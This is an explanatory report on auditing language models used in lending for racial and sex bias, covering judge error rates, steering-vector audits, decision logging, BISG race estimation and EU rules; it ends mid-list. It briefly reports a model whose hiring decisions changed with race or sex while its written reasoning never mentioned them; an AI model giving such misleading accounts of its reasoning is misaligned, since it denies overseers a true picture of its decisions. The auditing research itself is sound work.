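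High agreement doesn't answer the objection about shared bias, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a judge flags summaries that leave out a favourable fact. Let $\pi$ be the share of summaries that do so, $t$ the share of those that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of the other summaries that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged is

$$t\pi+f(1-\pi).$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the judge shrinks any real gap but cannot create one. Suppose instead that $\pi$ is 10 percent and $t$ is 90 percent for both groups, but $f$ is 2 percent for White applicants and 5 percent for Black applicants. The judge then flags 10.8 percent of summaries for White applicants and 13.5 percent for Black applicants. It reports a gap of 2.7 points when the true rates are equal, even though it is right about 96 percent of the time.

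The bank should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts and calculate its error rates for each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes how to build such error rates into the final estimate. Removing names before the judge sees the summaries also helps, as does asking whether a summary mentions the overdraft instead of whether it is biased. Chhun and colleagues' objection is convincing when the judge decides what is discriminatory, but much less so when it only checks whether a summary mentions the overdraft.

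### When to test again

A test result can go out of date when the developer updates the model or when the prompt or the applicants change. Chhun and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring with periodic reviews. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a system that affects lending decisions.

| What changes | What to run | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, filters or the developer's hidden instructions | All pairs through the old and new versions | Before switching |
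| Prompt, file layout, settings or reference documents | All pairs with the new set-up, in several wordings | Before release |
| Applicants, for example through a new region, product or language | New pairs made from recent files | Before a planned launch, or as soon as the bank notices the shift |
| Nothing that the bank knows of | About 200 fixed files, compared with their earlier answers | Monthly |
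| Nothing for a year | The full test, with new files | Yearly |

The monthly check is meant to catch unannounced updates. If more answers have changed than would normally change between identical reruns, something in the system is different, and the bank should run the full test. Two hundred files are too few to measure a small gap between groups.

Comparing two versions takes more pairs than testing one. To detect a 3-point change in the gap, the bank needs about 1,900 pairs if 11 percent disagree under each version and the disagreements are unrelated. A useful precaution from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is to compare two samples from the same version first, because a change detected there would show a fault in the method.

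Frequent testing also creates a multiple comparisons problem. Twelve monthly tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. When a routine check gives a significant result, the bank can repeat it on fresh files before replacing the model, because chance alone would make both tests significant only once in 400 tries.

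## Examining the internal workings of open-weight models

The tests described so far need only the model's answers, so a bank can run them on any model. With an open-weight model, the bank can also inspect and change the calculations behind an answer. It can check whether information about race or sex is present inside the model and whether that information can change a decision, though it still cannot trace a bias back to the hidden training data.

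Open-weight models also have practical advantages. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, expect banks to run these models on their own computers, which keeps applicants' data in-house. Nobody can then update the model without the bank's knowledge, and the bank can set it up to give the same answer each time for the same file.

Another reason to look inside a model is that its written reasoning is unreliable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

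### Activations, probes and steering vectors

When a language model processes a loan file, it converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in a series of layers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on what the file contains, whereas the model's weights are the same for every file. Google's Gemma-3-12B, for example, has 48 layers, each of which produces 3,840 numbers per token. The list for the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, can include information from anywhere in the file.

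Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of numbers, although some are more complicated. No single number in the list represents race or income.

A probing classifier, or probe, is a simple statistical model trained to predict something about an input from the generative model's activations alone. A tester might record the activations for 1,000 letters from applicants whose ethnicity is known, fit a logistic regression to 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If the letters come equally from two groups and the probe is right 90 percent of the time, the activations contain information about ethnicity. The applicants' names could explain this result. If the tester removes the names before recording the activations and the probe still succeeds, the activations contain information about ethnicity drawn from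 the rest of the letter.

A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information. Steering can, at least in part, because it changes the activations and checks whether the answer changes too. The tester averages the activations for files with Black names, $\bar{h}_B$, and for the same files with White names, $\bar{h}_W$. The difference is the steering vector:

$$v=\bar{h}_B-\bar{h}_W.$$

While the model is processing a new file, the tester adds a multiple of this vector to its activations $h$:

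$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the model's internal numbers for the file towards the Black average, and a negative $\alpha$ moves them towards the White average. The model then finishes its calculation from the altered numbers, but the text of the file doesn't change.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for Black names and (1, 5) for White names. The steering vector is then (2, 0). If a file has activations of (1.5, 7), adding half the vector gives (2.5, 7). To correct bias instead of testing for it, the tester can set every file to the midpoint between the two averages along this direction, giving (2, 7) for this file. The second number, which might carry information about income, stays the same.

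### Steering a credit-scoring model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into a six-step audit. For credit scoring, it worked as follows:

1. Describe the use. A bank asks the model whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk.
2. State the requirement. The applicant's sex should not affect the answer.
3. Prepare the files. The researchers converted 1,000 profiles from a German credit dataset into text and gave the applicant's sex as "unknown".
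4. Find the gender direction. They used sentences containing gender stereotypes, written by ChatGPT and unrelated to lending, and gave more weight to those that the model itself linked strongly with men or women.
5. Steer each file. They removed any gender signal along this direction, then added the vector at 11 strengths from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), recording the probability of a "bad" rating each time.
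6. Fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the sensitivity score, which the bank compares with the largest value it is willing to tolerate.

They compared this with two paired tests, one that stated the applicant's sex and one that used names. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model rated women as less risky than men.

| Model | Sex stated in the prompt | Most strongly gendered names | Steering |
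|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (trained further on finance) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

A bank that only switched "male" to "female" in the prompt would have found almost no bias in Llama-3.1-8B. It would also have got the direction wrong for the finance model. The names support the steering result, which matters because a real application contains a name and nobody had altered the activations in that test. (For a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, every method gave a gap of less than 2 points, though two of the paper's tables disagree on which figure belongs to which method.)

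However, the agreement with names depends heavily on which names are used. When Cyberey and colleagues included names that were slightly less one-sided, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points. The columns are also on different scales. The first two give the gap between men and women, while the slope gives the change for one unit of steering. Going from fully masculine to fully feminine takes two units, which produces a change of about 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B, well above anything the names produced.

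The researchers also checked whether steering affected how the model handled an applicant's finances by measuring how much of the variation in the ratings came from each financial variable. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the gender vector had little effect on how the model handled the rest of the file.

Steering did not always reveal more bias. In a university admissions task, stating the applicant's race changed Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate by 3.18 points in favour of Black applicants, while steering changed it by 0.88 or 0.14 points, depending on which texts the researchers used to build the vector. In a task about criminal convictions, one legal model scored 19.66 with one set of texts and 4.62 with another. A bank that uses this method should build at least two vectors from different texts and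 report both results.

### Equal approval rates with race information inside

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) began with a model that passes a paired test for racial bias. They invented 1,500 mortgage applications, made two copies of each, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name, and asked Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny each copy.

The model approved 27.27 percent of the White versions and 27.13 percent of the Black ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, of which 12 favoured the White version and 10 the Black one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.83. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small average gap.

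An average can hide gaps at particular credit scores, so they also ran a regression. In simplified form it is

$$Y_i=c+\beta B_i+\sum_k\left(\gamma_k+\delta_k B_i\right)S_{ik}+\text{controls}_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the decision on application $i$, $B_i$ is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one, and $S_{ik}$ is 1 if the credit score falls in band $k$. The controls are income, loan amount, location and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The racial gap in band $k$ is $\beta+\delta_k$. The researchers found no significant gap in the decisions or in how strongly the model preferred approval to denial.

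The average difference between the model's activations for the Black and White versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it before answering. The growth is less striking relative to the size of the activations, because the difference was only about 1 percent of that size both in the middle of the model and near the end.

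In layers 18 to 24, the strongest steering towards the Black average turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applications with White names into denials. But steering denied applications with Black names towards the White average rarely produced an approval.

The strongest steering multiplied the vector by 40, which made it about 40 percent as large as the activations it was added to. Adding the vector once would shift a file's activations by the average difference that a Black name makes, and the paired test had already shown that a change of that size affects almost no decisions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a race signal many times stronger than the one a name produces.

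A push that large might cause denials whatever the vector represented. As a check, the researchers built vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. Comparing vectors of equal length would better test whether race itself was responsible.

The other two models had even-handed outputs and differences that grew from layer to layer, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering strong enough to have an effect made the answers incoherent.

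### Correcting loan terms inside the model

Cook and Kazinnik used steering to reduce bias as well as to study it. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and asked five open-weight models what interest rate to offer each one, first as a Black applicant and then as a White one. In a second version they replaced the stated race with a university, either the historically Black Howard University or Brigham Young University. (Brigham Young is also a Mormon university, so the models may have responded to religion as well.)

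They built the correction from pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. For each pair, they took the difference in activations at every layer, and used the main pattern in these differences as the steering vector. They then tried a range of strengths and kept the one that left the smallest gap. The table gives the average size of the gap in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), ignoring its direction.

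| Model | Race stated, before | After | University given, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Command R 34B | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Command R+ 104B | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |

Across these tests and a simpler set that gave only the credit score, the gap fell by about a third on average and by 72 percent at most, but it never disappeared. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, still offered different rates within 10 of the 197 pairs, down from 31.

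These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction on the same 197 profiles they used to measure its success. A bank should choose the strength on one set of files and measure the result on another. The correction's effect on accuracy is also unknown. The abstract claims that the correction did not impair performance, but the paper reports no test of whether the corrected rates still matched applicants' risk.

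A bigger obstacle to using the correction is that they applied it to only one racial group. A bank would have to know each applicant's race and process applications differently because of it, which is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. In some cases they steered White applicants towards the terms offered to Black applicants. If those terms were worse, the correction closed the gap without helping anyone.

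Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by moving every file to the midpoint between the groups, as in the two-number example. They took the race and gender directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés in four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. With realistic job details in the prompt, the models had favoured Black and female candidates by up to 11 percentage points. The correction reduced every gap to below 2.5 points. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only indication of race.

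The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. A lender should still measure any loss in performance on its own task, because a model can keep its general knowledge and become worse at ranking credit risks.

Cook and Kazinnik think corrections inside the model are necessary because instructions to be fair may only mask a bias. They base this on how deeply information about race seemed to be embedded in the models, especially in the interest rate task, where it showed up in the early layers. They did not test such instructions, but Karvonen and Marks found that several wordings stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. This finding is much stronger evidence for the same view.

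### Whether latent bias matters when decisions are fair

Tripathy and Buckmann want auditors to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs, because a bias that is suppressed under one prompt could return under another. Their best evidence is that they also produced racial gaps without steering, both with reworded instructions that never openly asked for discrimination and with a very small amount of further training. A bank changes its prompts all the time, and it may train an open-weight model on its own files, so it could bring back a suppressed bias by accident.

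There is also some evidence that changing a model's associations changes its decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, retrained three small open-weight models to link money troubles equally with men and women. When they used the models to make predictions about people, such as whether someone had a job or was a good credit risk, 23 of 27 measures of the gap between men and women improved, with no significant loss of accuracy. The worst exception was in the credit data, where the gap in favourable predictions by Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.0 to 11.8 percentage points.

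The opposing view is that applicants are harmed by decisions, so an association that never affects a decision is not a reason to reject a model. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether associations affect decisions, using Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave people with elite surnames a 62-point higher probability of having gone to prestigious schools and universities than people with common surnames. When it scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the average difference was 0.01 points. Across eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20.

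Because that estimate comes from only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. Abdullah X also measured associations by asking questions, without looking at activations. But the result fits earlier research, including a 2021 comparison of hundreds of models by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which found no reliable correlation between internal measures of bias and bias in use. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting findings to researchers using different measures for the two. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that measures of outputs may better predict harm in particular tasks.

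The dispute is largely about whether anything in a real application could move the activations as far as steering does. A name alone clearly didn't in the Gemma experiment. Several clues to the same group in one letter might move them further, though nobody has shown that they would move them nearly 40 times as far as a name does. Cyberey and colleagues have the more convincing design because they scaled their vector to the range of gender signals in ordinary sentences and then looked for the same bias using names.

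If steering reveals a dependence on race, a bank should follow their example and try to reproduce it with stronger combinations of names and other clues, and with the different prompts it might use. If it succeeds, it has found a bias that could affect customers. If it fails after a thorough search, the steering result alone is weak grounds for rejecting the model, but it is a good reason to repeat the paired tests whenever the prompt changes or the model is trained further.

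Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic vectors does not systematically change outcomes. This test would need a limit on the size of the vector, since a model could otherwise fail simply because the tester added a large enough one. A requirement that no probe can detect race would be worse, because almost any model that can process a name would fail it.

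### From small open models to large closed ones

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the evidence on how model size affects bias is mixed. *Redirected, Not Removed* cites research finding that explicit bias fell as models grew but implicit bias rose, so latent associations may well persist in the largest models. In the loan study, Llama 3.1 had a much larger gap at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, while Command R+ had a smaller gap than Command R, which is a third its size. The researchers compressed the larger models to fit their hardware, which may have affected the results.

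Closed models can be compared with open-weight ones only by their outputs. Karvonen and Marks found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt described the employer and asked for a yes or no. The open-weight models had a similar bias under similar conditions. The internal cause may be similar too, but outputs alone aren't enough to confirm that, and users of closed models can't apply the correction that worked on the open-weight ones.

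The details of the internal findings are even less likely to apply to other models. Race steering produced opposite patterns in Gemma and Qwen, two open-weight models of about the same size, so neither is a sound basis for predicting what happens inside GPT or Claude. A bank also can't use one model's steering vector in another, because the same position in the activations means something different in each.

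A bank that rents a closed model can still use a small open-weight model to look for names, phrases and prompts that might trigger bias, then try them on the closed model in a paired test. To learn about the closed model's internals, the bank would need the developer to run the steering test on the bank's prompt and files and report how strong the steering had to be to change the decisions.

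## Measuring decisions in operation when race or sex is not recorded

A bank cannot learn how it treats applicants by testing the language model alone, because the model is only one part of the process. Fixed rules may reject some applicants before their applications reach the model, a statistical model may combine the language model's score with other variables, and staff may overrule the result. Chhun and colleagues point out that decision thresholds, the degree of automation and human intervention can affect fairness as much as the algorithm does. They also doubt that human review is a reliable safeguard, since people tend to trust a system's recommendations too much and have their own biases.

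### Logging decisions and comparing groups at each stage

To measure the whole process, the bank needs to log enough to reconstruct each decision. The log should include the documents the model received, the versions of the model and prompt, the model's full output, any rule that applied, the final score, the staff member's decision and the terms of the loan. It should also include requests for extra documents, delays and withdrawals, because applicants who give up do not appear among the refusals.

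The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law requires. Six months is too short to learn whether someone repays a three-year loan, so a bank that wants to compare repayment needs to keep the relevant records longer.

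With the log, the bank can compare groups at each stage. Suppose it finds these pass rates:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the eligibility rules | 90% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Completes the application after document checks | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |
| Gets approval | 80% | 79% | 0.99 |
| Whole process | 68% | 59% | 0.86 |

The three stage ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, so most of the gap comes from the document checks. A model that flags deposits linked to foreign-sounding names, as in the MortarBench experiment, could cause such a gap. If the bank had compared approval rates only among completed applications, it would have found almost no difference.

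Each stage includes only the applicants who passed the earlier ones, which can make a later stage look fairer than it is. If the document checks drove away mostly weaker applicants from group B, the group B applicants who remain should be stronger than those from group A, and nearly equal approval rates at the last stage would be a reason to investigate.

### Rerunning the same cases without the model's output

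The stage comparison locates a gap but does not show how much of it the language model causes. The bank can measure this by rerunning past applications with the language model's output removed. Suppose the language model scores covering letters from 1 to 5, and a statistical model uses that score to approve or refuse applications. The bank runs 5,000 applications as usual, then runs them again with every letter score set to the average.

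| | Group A (4,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the letter score | 70% approved | 60% approved | 10 points |
| Without it | 69% approved | 63% approved | 6 points |

The letter score accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from the rules and the remaining variables, so changing the language model would not remove them.

Using the same applicants in both runs makes the estimate much more precise, as pairing does in a test with names. If the letter score changed 160 decisions in group A and 50 in group B, the 95 percent interval for its contribution is about 2.5 to 5.5 points. With different applicants in each run, the interval would be about −1 to 9 points, so the bank could not rule out zero.

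The result also depends on what replaces the score. Setting it to the average shows the score's effect in the current system. If the bank instead retrains the statistical model without the score, other variables may reproduce some of its effect, including some of its bias. Retraining is the better test for a bank deciding whether to stop using the language model. The bank should also compare accuracy with and without the score, since a score that widens the gap without improving predictions is hard to defend. Removing the score could also widen the gap, for example if the letters contain good evidence about people with short credit histories.

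Summaries require a different test because an underwriter who has read one cannot then decide the same file as if they had not. The bank can withhold the model's summary for a random share of new applications, or have different underwriters decide the same old files with and without it. The assignment has to be random because, if underwriters could choose, they might use the summaries mainly for difficult files, and the comparison would then partly reflect that difficulty.

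### Estimating race from names and addresses

All these comparisons require the bank to know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders collect data on race, but the law generally forbids lenders from requiring it for other kinds of credit. In Europe, most of the banks and insurers that took part in workshops with France's supervisor collected only sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance policies. As Chhun and colleagues explain, a bank can use sex and age under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because these, unlike ethnic origin, do not count as sensitive data.

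American lenders and regulators often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. For surname $s$, area $g$ and racial group $r$, the formula is

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ who live in that area. The denominator sums over all groups.

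Suppose there are only two groups and the surname gives even odds between them. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.04 percent of the first group and 0.01 percent of the second, so it is four times as common among the first group. The probability that the applicant belongs to the first group is

$$\frac{0.5\times 4}{0.5\times 4+0.5\times 1}=0.8.$$

If the first group makes up a fifth of the national population, the area has equal numbers of both groups, not 80 percent from the first. The probability is still 0.8 because a surname shared by equal numbers of people from each group nationally must be four times as common within the first group as within the other. The surname and the address are therefore separate evidence, and both favour the first group.

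BISG's name data comes from the US Census Bureau, whose April 2026 release covers 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names. A common extension of BISG uses first names as well. About 10 percent of Americans have a surname that is not on the list, and for them standard BISG uses only the address. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) checked the method against voter files from North Carolina and Florida, where people state their own race. Surnames were missing from the list for 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters, 10 to 12 percent of Hispanic voters and 6 to 11 percent of White voters. For Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than the baseline. Dasanaike and Imai got better results by training a neural network to estimate race from the spelling and structure of full names.

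BISG also assumes that among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. This assumption often fails because the racial categories are broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have higher incomes.

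The errors can also follow a pattern. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, checked estimates that included first names against recorded race and found that they overstated the chance that non-White people were White. Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG overestimated the White share of the population in wealthy areas. Errors linked to wealth matter particularly in lending, because wealthier people are also more likely to be approved.

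Few countries outside the United States publish the necessary name data. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) replace these data with lists of names typical of each group, which a researcher can compile from other sources or generate with a language model. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) suggests using language models to infer ethnicity directly. An auditor who does this should use a different model from the one under audit, which might misclassify the same names it treats unfairly.

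### How cut-offs and weights distort the gap

BISG estimates the probability that each applicant belongs to each racial or ethnic group, but the bank still has to turn those probabilities into approval rates for each group. The method it uses can change the result considerably. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in enforcement, including a case against a car lender that led to a $98 million fine. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the bureau's published description did not explain how it turned the probabilities into estimates of disparity.

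One method uses a cut-off. The bank assigns everyone with a probability above, say, 80 percent to a group and leaves out anyone it cannot classify. Weighting instead counts each person partly in every group. If $p_{ir}$ is the probability that applicant $i$ belongs to group $r$, and $Y_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the group's estimated approval rate is

$$\hat{\mu}_r=\frac{\sum_i p_{ir}Y_i}{\sum_i p_{ir}}.$$

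An example based on *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how both can go wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The bank knows only where people live, so its cut-off puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B.

| Approval rates | True gap | Cut-off | Weighting |
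|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0%, for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: A 90%, B 60%. Poor area: A 40%, B 10% | 50 points | 62 points | 25 points |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

In the first row, the cut-off counts the 30 approved people from group B as members of group A, and the 30 refused people from group A as members of group B. Weighting gives the right answer because neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. In the second row, group B does worse than its neighbours. Weighting divides each neighbourhood's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers, which hides the difference between neighbours and halves the measured gap. In the third row, group B does better than its neighbours, and both methods overstate its disadvantage.

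Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. The records include race, so the researchers could calculate the true gaps. Cut-offs overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off to 90 percent made the overstatement worse and left 63 percent of applicants unclassified.

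Weighting can greatly underestimate a large difference. McCartan and colleagues used BISG to estimate the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters in North Carolina. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting, the most popular way of using the probabilities, gave 24.1. Their own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. Race is unusually closely linked to party, even among neighbours, so the error for loans may well be smaller.

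BIRDiE compares people with different surnames in the same area. It assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are taken into account. Any remaining difference in outcomes between surnames must then come from race. McCartan and colleagues find this assumption more believable than the one behind weighting, except for decisions that use the surname directly.

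That exception matters here because a language model usually reads the applicant's name. If the model marks down a Black applicant called Washington more than a Black applicant called Miller, its decisions violate BIRDiE's assumption. The bank can check for this with a paired test that changes only the surname, or it can remove names before the model reads the file. If it can do neither, it should report the gap under both methods and not present either figure as exact. The true gap may not lie between the two figures.

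The usual margin of error is also too narrow. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, show that standard software leaves out the uncertainty in the race estimates. Their resampling method includes this uncertainty but does not correct a biased estimate. A bank that also offers mortgages can check for such bias by hiding the recorded race of its mortgage applicants, estimating the gap from their names and addresses, and comparing the estimate with the true figure. The result may not carry over exactly to credit card customers, but it is better than relying on a study of voters.

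### Self-report, a trusted third party and linked records

The bank could avoid these problems by asking applicants their race or sex. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders can do so if answering is voluntary and applicants understand that their answers will not affect the decision and will be used only to check compliance. The main difficulty is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from a minority group and then asks all of them their race. If half of the approved applicants answer but only a quarter of the refused ones do, the approval rate among those who answer is 75 percent, compared with 60 percent for the whole group. Asking before the decision prevents the outcome from affecting who answers, though people who expect a refusal may still be less willing to answer.

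A trusted third party could hold the data on race instead of the bank. The bank would send it a list of decisions and receive only totals for each group, so that no one who decides on loans sees an applicant's race. The third party would still need enough personal details to match the decisions to its data on race, and it would have to withhold totals for very small groups because those totals could reveal an individual's race.

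Linking decisions to census or other government records can produce better data than either method, without contacting applicants. Derby and colleagues, for example, linked US tax records to data containing race and ethnicity. But banks cannot normally get such records about individuals, so a statistical agency or supervisor would have to do the linking. Linking makes more sense for occasionally checking the bank's estimates than for monthly monitoring.

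### Comparing repayment among people with the same score

Even with perfect data on race, a gap in approval rates does not show whether a lender judged applicants' risk correctly. Outcome tests address this by comparing what happened after the decision. Among borrowers with the same score, equal shares of each group should repay. An insurer can likewise check whether customers with the same risk score make similar claims across groups. This is a form of sufficiency, which requires a given score or decision to correspond to the same likelihood of an outcome in every group.

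Suppose that among borrowers with a final score of 600, 9 percent of native English speakers default, but only 5 percent of those who wrote their covering letters in a second language. The bank has overestimated the second group's risk. To see whether the language model is responsible, the bank can recalculate the final scores without the letter score and check whether the two groups still default at different rates when their scores are the same.

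Comparing default rates among all approved borrowers can be misleading. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone with a default risk of 10 percent or less. In group A, half of the approved borrowers have a risk of 2 percent and half have a risk of 8 percent, so 5 percent of them default. In group B, a quarter have a risk of 2 percent and the rest have a risk of 8 percent, so 6.5 percent default. The default rates differ even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Comparing people with the same score avoids it.

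A larger problem is that the bank has no repayment data for applicants it refused. If a model refuses every baker who writes clumsy English, the bank's records cannot show that some of them would have repaid. People approved despite a low score are not a safe substitute, because an underwriter may have chosen them for reasons not in the log. The bank can approve a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold, but this costs money and reveals nothing about people with much lower scores. It can also look for refused applicants' later loans from other lenders, though these may have had different terms and many people will have none.

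Outcomes also take a long time to observe. By the time a three-year loan ends, the developer has probably replaced the model that assessed the application. Missed payments in the first six months are an earlier but rougher measure.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for this kind of test. It examined a large American online lender whose approvals and prices were fully automated. The lender used conventional machine learning, not generative AI, but the method needs only data on decisions and payments, so it would also work for a process that includes a language model.

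The main data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, with every monthly repayment. A second set covered 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refusals. The researchers also had all the variables the lender used to assess risk. The lender had estimated race with BISG and sex from first names, and the researchers used the estimated probabilities as weights. Repeating the analyses with each person's most likely group gave similar results.

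The main measure was profit. If a lender sets interest rates accurately for risk, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return, so a higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged it too much. The researchers combined each group's loans and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the amount lent. For example, a $100 loan repaid with a single payment of $108 a year later has a return of 8 percent.

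Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore received better terms, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the low returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. One was that the lender intended them, since it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and these borrowers might have been safer. But they were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's target returns for them were among the highest. The other was that these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for.

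The most likely cause was error in the lender's risk estimates. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The lender's prices fit this explanation, because among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women less often than men.

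Adding race and sex to the model corrected these errors but raised the AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, only from 0.665 to 0.667. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement. Using the corrected model would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5, but US law does not allow lenders to use race or sex in this way.

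A paired test would have found nothing, since the lender's model did not use race or sex. A comparison of interest rates might even have suggested that the lender was overcharging Black borrowers, because it aimed for higher returns from them. But the profit test assumes that fair prices should match risk, and someone who thinks lenders should not pass on the effects of past discrimination could still object to those prices. The test is also a poor check on approvals, because a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still show equal returns. The researchers also warn that the race estimates may make the gaps look smaller than they are.

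### European rules on using sensitive data to detect bias

In Europe, the GDPR lets a bank process data that reveals ethnic origin, religion or health only under limited exceptions, such as explicit consent. The same rule probably covers ethnicity estimated from a surname, so a bank that uses BISG to compare ethnic groups is unlikely to avoid it.

The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It extended the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers' own actions can also cause bias.

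The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary. The bank must meet all of these conditions:

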